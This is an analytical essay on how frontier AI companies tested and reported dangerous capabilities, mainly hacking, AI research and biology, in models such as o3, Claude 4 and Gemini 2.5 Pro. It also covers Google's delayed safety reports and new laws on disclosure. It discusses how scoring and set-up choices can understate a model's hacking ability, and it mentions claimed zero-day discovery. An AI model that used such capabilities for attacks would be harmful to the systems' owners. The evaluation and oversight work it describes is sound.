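The formula applies to a single task and gives misleading results when applied to an average over many tasks. With internet access, OpenAI's Deep Research solved 29.6% of professional hacking challenges per attempt. If every challenge had been equally difficult, 12 attempts would have raised the score to more than 98%, but it rose to 70%. The model could evidently solve some challenges easily and had almost no chance of solving others, however often it tried.

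Giving a model several attempts is the better measure when failure has few consequences and success is obvious, as when a hacker can practise on a copy of the target and see at once whether the attack has worked. Giving it one attempt is fairer when a mistake would alert the defenders or when the user cannot tell which answer is right. OpenAI gave a similar reason for counting single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, saying that the model, like a human engineer, has to submit its change without seeing the tests used to check it.

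Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt on AI research tasks. This is mostly right for OpenAI but too broad for Anthropic. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported the best of multiple runs on some tasks, including one where Opus 4 made a piece of code run about 73 times faster. The complaint doesn't apply to the hacking tests, where all three companies allowed many attempts.

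### How much the examples prove

Stein-Perlman made a strong general claim, that the models' reported capabilities were "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than their real ones. His main evidence consists of three comparisons:

- **Anthropic and RE-Bench.** On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, which he calls Sonnet 3.6. METR had obtained 0.51 with the predecessor.
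- **Google DeepMind and AI research.** The company first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.
- **Meta and hacking.** Meta concluded from low scores that its models were far from being able to disrupt cybersecurity. Other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

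It is unclear how much of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's RE-Bench results reflects weak testing by Anthropic. The gap looks damaging because, for one model, it is ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. But Anthropic had modified the tasks, and had warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. METR's method also lets a model divide a fixed amount of time among several runs and keep the best result, which raises the score without any improvement in prompts or tools. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allowed that there might be a good reason for it and had written in May that he had not investigated how METR's scoring worked. He was right that Anthropic should have explained the gap. The comparison concerns older models, and the Claude 4 card has no RE-Bench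 results.

Google DeepMind's change is a clearer case of a reporting choice greatly changing a score. The pass@k formula does not explain the increase, because RE-Bench gives graded marks instead of counting tasks as solved or unsolved. The gain from keeping the best of several runs depends on how much the marks vary between runs. The company corrected its method before the June post appeared, and the higher score did not change its conclusion.

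Meta's case best supports the argument about elicitation, because when the other researchers changed the set-up, the result went from near failure to a perfect score. Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model was not dangerous at hacking, but argued that Meta's tests could not have shown this. However, Meta is not one of the three companies whose cards he mainly criticised, and all three gave their models tools in their hacking tests.

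He called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that public information did not allow a systematic analysis. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post added another example, saying that Sonnet 4 could find zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. The commenter said that the flaws were being disclosed but gave no details. Even if the claim is correct, finding some unknown flaws falls far short of running a large attack.

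The examples show that the choice of set-up and scoring can change a result severalfold, but not that the scores for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were typically that far off. Irregular's separate tests of o3 give some reason to doubt that the hacking scores were. Stein-Perlman's general claim that the scores understated the models' abilities is plausible, since even OpenAI regarded its scores as minimums, but he did not establish by how much. A company that says it has ruled out a capability still has to show that a better set-up would not have changed that conclusion. Anthropic's AI research tests left a wide enough margin to make this believable, but none of the three companies published enough about their hacking tests for a reader to check.

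## Were the reports published late, and has disclosure improved since?

Of the three reports, only Google's was late. OpenAI published its o3 card on 16 April 2025 and Anthropic published its Claude 4 card on 22 May, each on the day the models came out. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March but published no safety report for three weeks, and it published the results of its dangerous capability tests even later. California and the European Union have since made some reporting compulsory, but neither requires companies to explain publicly how they conclude from test results that a model is safe, which is what Stein-Perlman most wanted to know.

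### What Google published, and when

Google's information about Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What Google released | Information on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, free to use and labelled "experimental" | None |
| 16 April | A short card for the "preview" version | A mention of tests, without results |
| By 9 May | A longer card | Scores for biology, hacking, AI research and deception |
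| June | A technical report on all the Gemini 2.5 models | More detail on how Google ran the tests |

Google's April card mostly compared Gemini with rival models on ordinary benchmarks and reported that Gemini broke Google's content rules less often than an older model. Google added that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

By 9 May, Google had disclosed in that report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for help with hacking. The public had therefore been using the model for at least three weeks before learning this.

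It is still unclear whether Google finished its dangerous capability tests before 25 March. In the May card, Google said that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google assumes that if one model stays below the alert threshold, models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. It used the same reasoning for an updated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, and repeated only some of the hacking tests. This reasoning works if models improve gradually between rounds. But in June Google wrote that it had run its full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was markedly better than its predecessor, without saying when it ran them.

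The June report was also more open about a gap in the tests. One of Google's critical levels concerns a model that greatly speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Google had no dedicated test for this level and wrote that the model had "likely" not reached it, based on the model's results on a related test. The report's summary table left out "likely" and listed the level as not reached.

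### Did Google break its promises?

Google had promised governments that it would report on its models, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) set out for Fortune in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. They pointed to three sets of commitments:

- **The White House, July 2023.** Google agreed to publish a report for every major public model more powerful than the best then available. The report was to include dangerous capability tests, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them.
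- **The G7, October 2023.** Google signed up to a voluntary code that asks companies to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly.
- **The Seoul summit, May 2024.** Google agreed to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in them.

The newsletter Transformer, in *Google breaks its promises*, called the release of Gemini 2.5 one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. It noted that Google advertised the model as state of the art, which meant the White House commitments clearly covered it.

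Google gave several replies, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". Google told Fortune that a card was "forthcoming" and that it had tested the model before release. After the card came out, Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

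The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, since anyone could use the model for free and the label did nothing to limit misuse. Google has a better defence, which is that its promises to publish did not include a deadline. A company could also reasonably want a few weeks after release to write up its results, because a strict deadline might lead it to rush the tests. But most people would take a promise to report on public releases to mean a report at about the time of release, and Google could have said if it meant something else.

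A more serious possibility is that Google had not finished testing. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the April card "meager". Bankston thought the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before completing its tests and still hadn't completed them. He allowed that Google might instead have been holding the results back until the model's full release. Google told Fortune that it had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, but it did not mention the tests for dangerous capabilities, so its statement does not settle the matter.

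The complaint about outside testers is the best supported. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. PauseAI concluded that Google had broken the "spirit" of its Seoul promise to assess risks before release, and had explicitly broken its promise to explain the role of outsiders. PauseAI says Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card on 28 April but did not name them.

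*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter at the end of August calling Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. But Google took almost five months to answer a simple question. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the original release.

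The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would prevent the company from using the "experimental" label as a defence. They also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their work.

### Missing reports

OpenAI, like Google, has published system cards late or not at all. It released its Deep Research tool weeks before its system card, according to Nolan and Kahn. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

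OpenAI's reason is partly convincing, because if o3 is below the dangerous level, a weaker model probably is too. But the argument depends on the assessment of o3, which did not rule out dangerous capabilities in biology. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose risks it had assessed and reported.

Companies also have to decide how much to publish about each new version of a model. Google said it would publish its fuller report only once per model family. Bankston worried that Google might then skip versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. OpenAI has sometimes published a short supplement for an updated model, such as the GPT-5.1 addendum, which gave new results from the company's basic safety tests. By then, those tests also covered users in a mental health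 crisis and users who become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

Stein-Perlman did not complain about Google's dates in his June post. He was more concerned with what the reports left out and with companies that shared no results, such as Meta and Amazon. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he wrote that Meta's tests were "probably really bad", but that nobody could be sure because Meta would not say what it had done. He also wrote that xAI did not test its models for dangerous capabilities. On 10 February 2025, xAI had said it would release an updated safety policy within three months, but it missed that deadline.

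A year earlier, he said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies technically met most of their commitments, but often weakly. For example, they had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but the wording was so vague that a company could exclude many of the problems with its models and still arguably comply.

Wang, Huang and colleagues later also found large differences between companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company failed to act.

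### Does publishing test results matter?

In a comment under the June post, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results change companies' decisions much, and answered the question "So what?" with "I don't know". He thought good tests were better than nothing, but considered the companies' safety frameworks weak, or at least vague. He acknowledged that test results might help inform governments, but wrote that he didn't "really see it".

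The cards he criticised contain some evidence against this. Test results helped lead Anthropic to strengthen the protections on Claude Opus 4 and Google to speed up its countermeasures against hacking, though neither company withheld its model.

A company's stake in its results can also distort its judgment. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, which required stronger protection for a model that crossed a threshold. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he later said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He was explaining why Anthropic dropped binding commitments in the third version of the policy. His account is a good reason for outsiders to see the evidence, though it doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged any particular model.

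Transformer made a similar case for publication when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. It argued that nobody can hold self-regulating companies to good practice without knowing what they did. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Gemini was reportedly better than those models, but the public had no way to tell whether it carried the same risk.

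Publication has also exposed mistakes. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini's biology scores with those of human experts only because Google had published Gemini's scores, and other researchers could correct Meta's hacking results because they could rerun the same tests. These corrections came from outside the companies and cost far less than a new testing programme. They are probably the strongest reason to publish, even if Stein-Perlman is right that the companies rarely act on the results.

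### What Stein-Perlman asked for

Stein-Perlman ended the June post by asking for the explanations, which he thought should be easy, and for better elicitation and "some hard accountability", which he acknowledged would take more effort. He had complained that nothing obliged companies to show that they ran their tests well or interpreted the results properly.

An explanation takes little work to write, since a company should already have reasons for its conclusion. But it may be harder to publish than he suggests. If a company says in advance which result would worry it, carrying on as planned will be awkward when it gets that result. Karnofsky's remark suggests that this pressure is real.

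Disclosing a test's weaknesses doesn't fix them. After other researchers showed that Meta's hacking tests were badly set up, Meta published a new version. Stein-Perlman noted that Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but used the same method again.

Google's June report partly met both requests. It described the set-up of the hacking tests and added some human comparisons that had been missing. The hardest hacking challenges were at the level of an experienced professional, and on the AI research tasks the model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. But Google still did not publish its alert thresholds or compare the biology scores with those of human experts.

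Companies' policies also cover these subjects more than they once did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven of 12 company policies covered elicitation and all 12 covered accountability. But a policy can mention accountability without giving anyone outside the company power over it.

By 2026, outside assessors saw some improvement in testing. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with various outside testers. Anthropic came first in the other five areas.

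### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

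Under this law, Google could not easily repeat its three-week silence. SB 53 exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, and a company might use that exemption to defend another "experimental" release, but this would be hard to argue for a free product open to everyone.

SB 53 does less to meet Stein-Perlman's request for explanations. Developers must describe in a general framework how they set and assess their thresholds, but they don't have to compare a model with human experts or say what result would have changed their conclusion about it.

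The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes much closer. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They have to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is almost exactly what Stein-Perlman wanted. They also agree to match the elicitation that real misusers could achieve and, in most cases, to use independent evaluators.

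However, the full reports go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries at most, so outside researchers may be no better able to check the reasoning than they were in June 2025. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, though they still have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the code is meant to help them do.

Both sets of rules rely partly on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit SaferAI, noted that legislators increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, and assessed what 12 of them commit companies to do. A company can follow a vague framework and report on it faithfully while disclosing little about the danger.

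### Weaker commitments

Lawmakers have tightened the rules on reporting, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

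In the week o3 came out, Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI's new framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under such a policy, a company could honestly report that its model had crossed a threshold and still release it.
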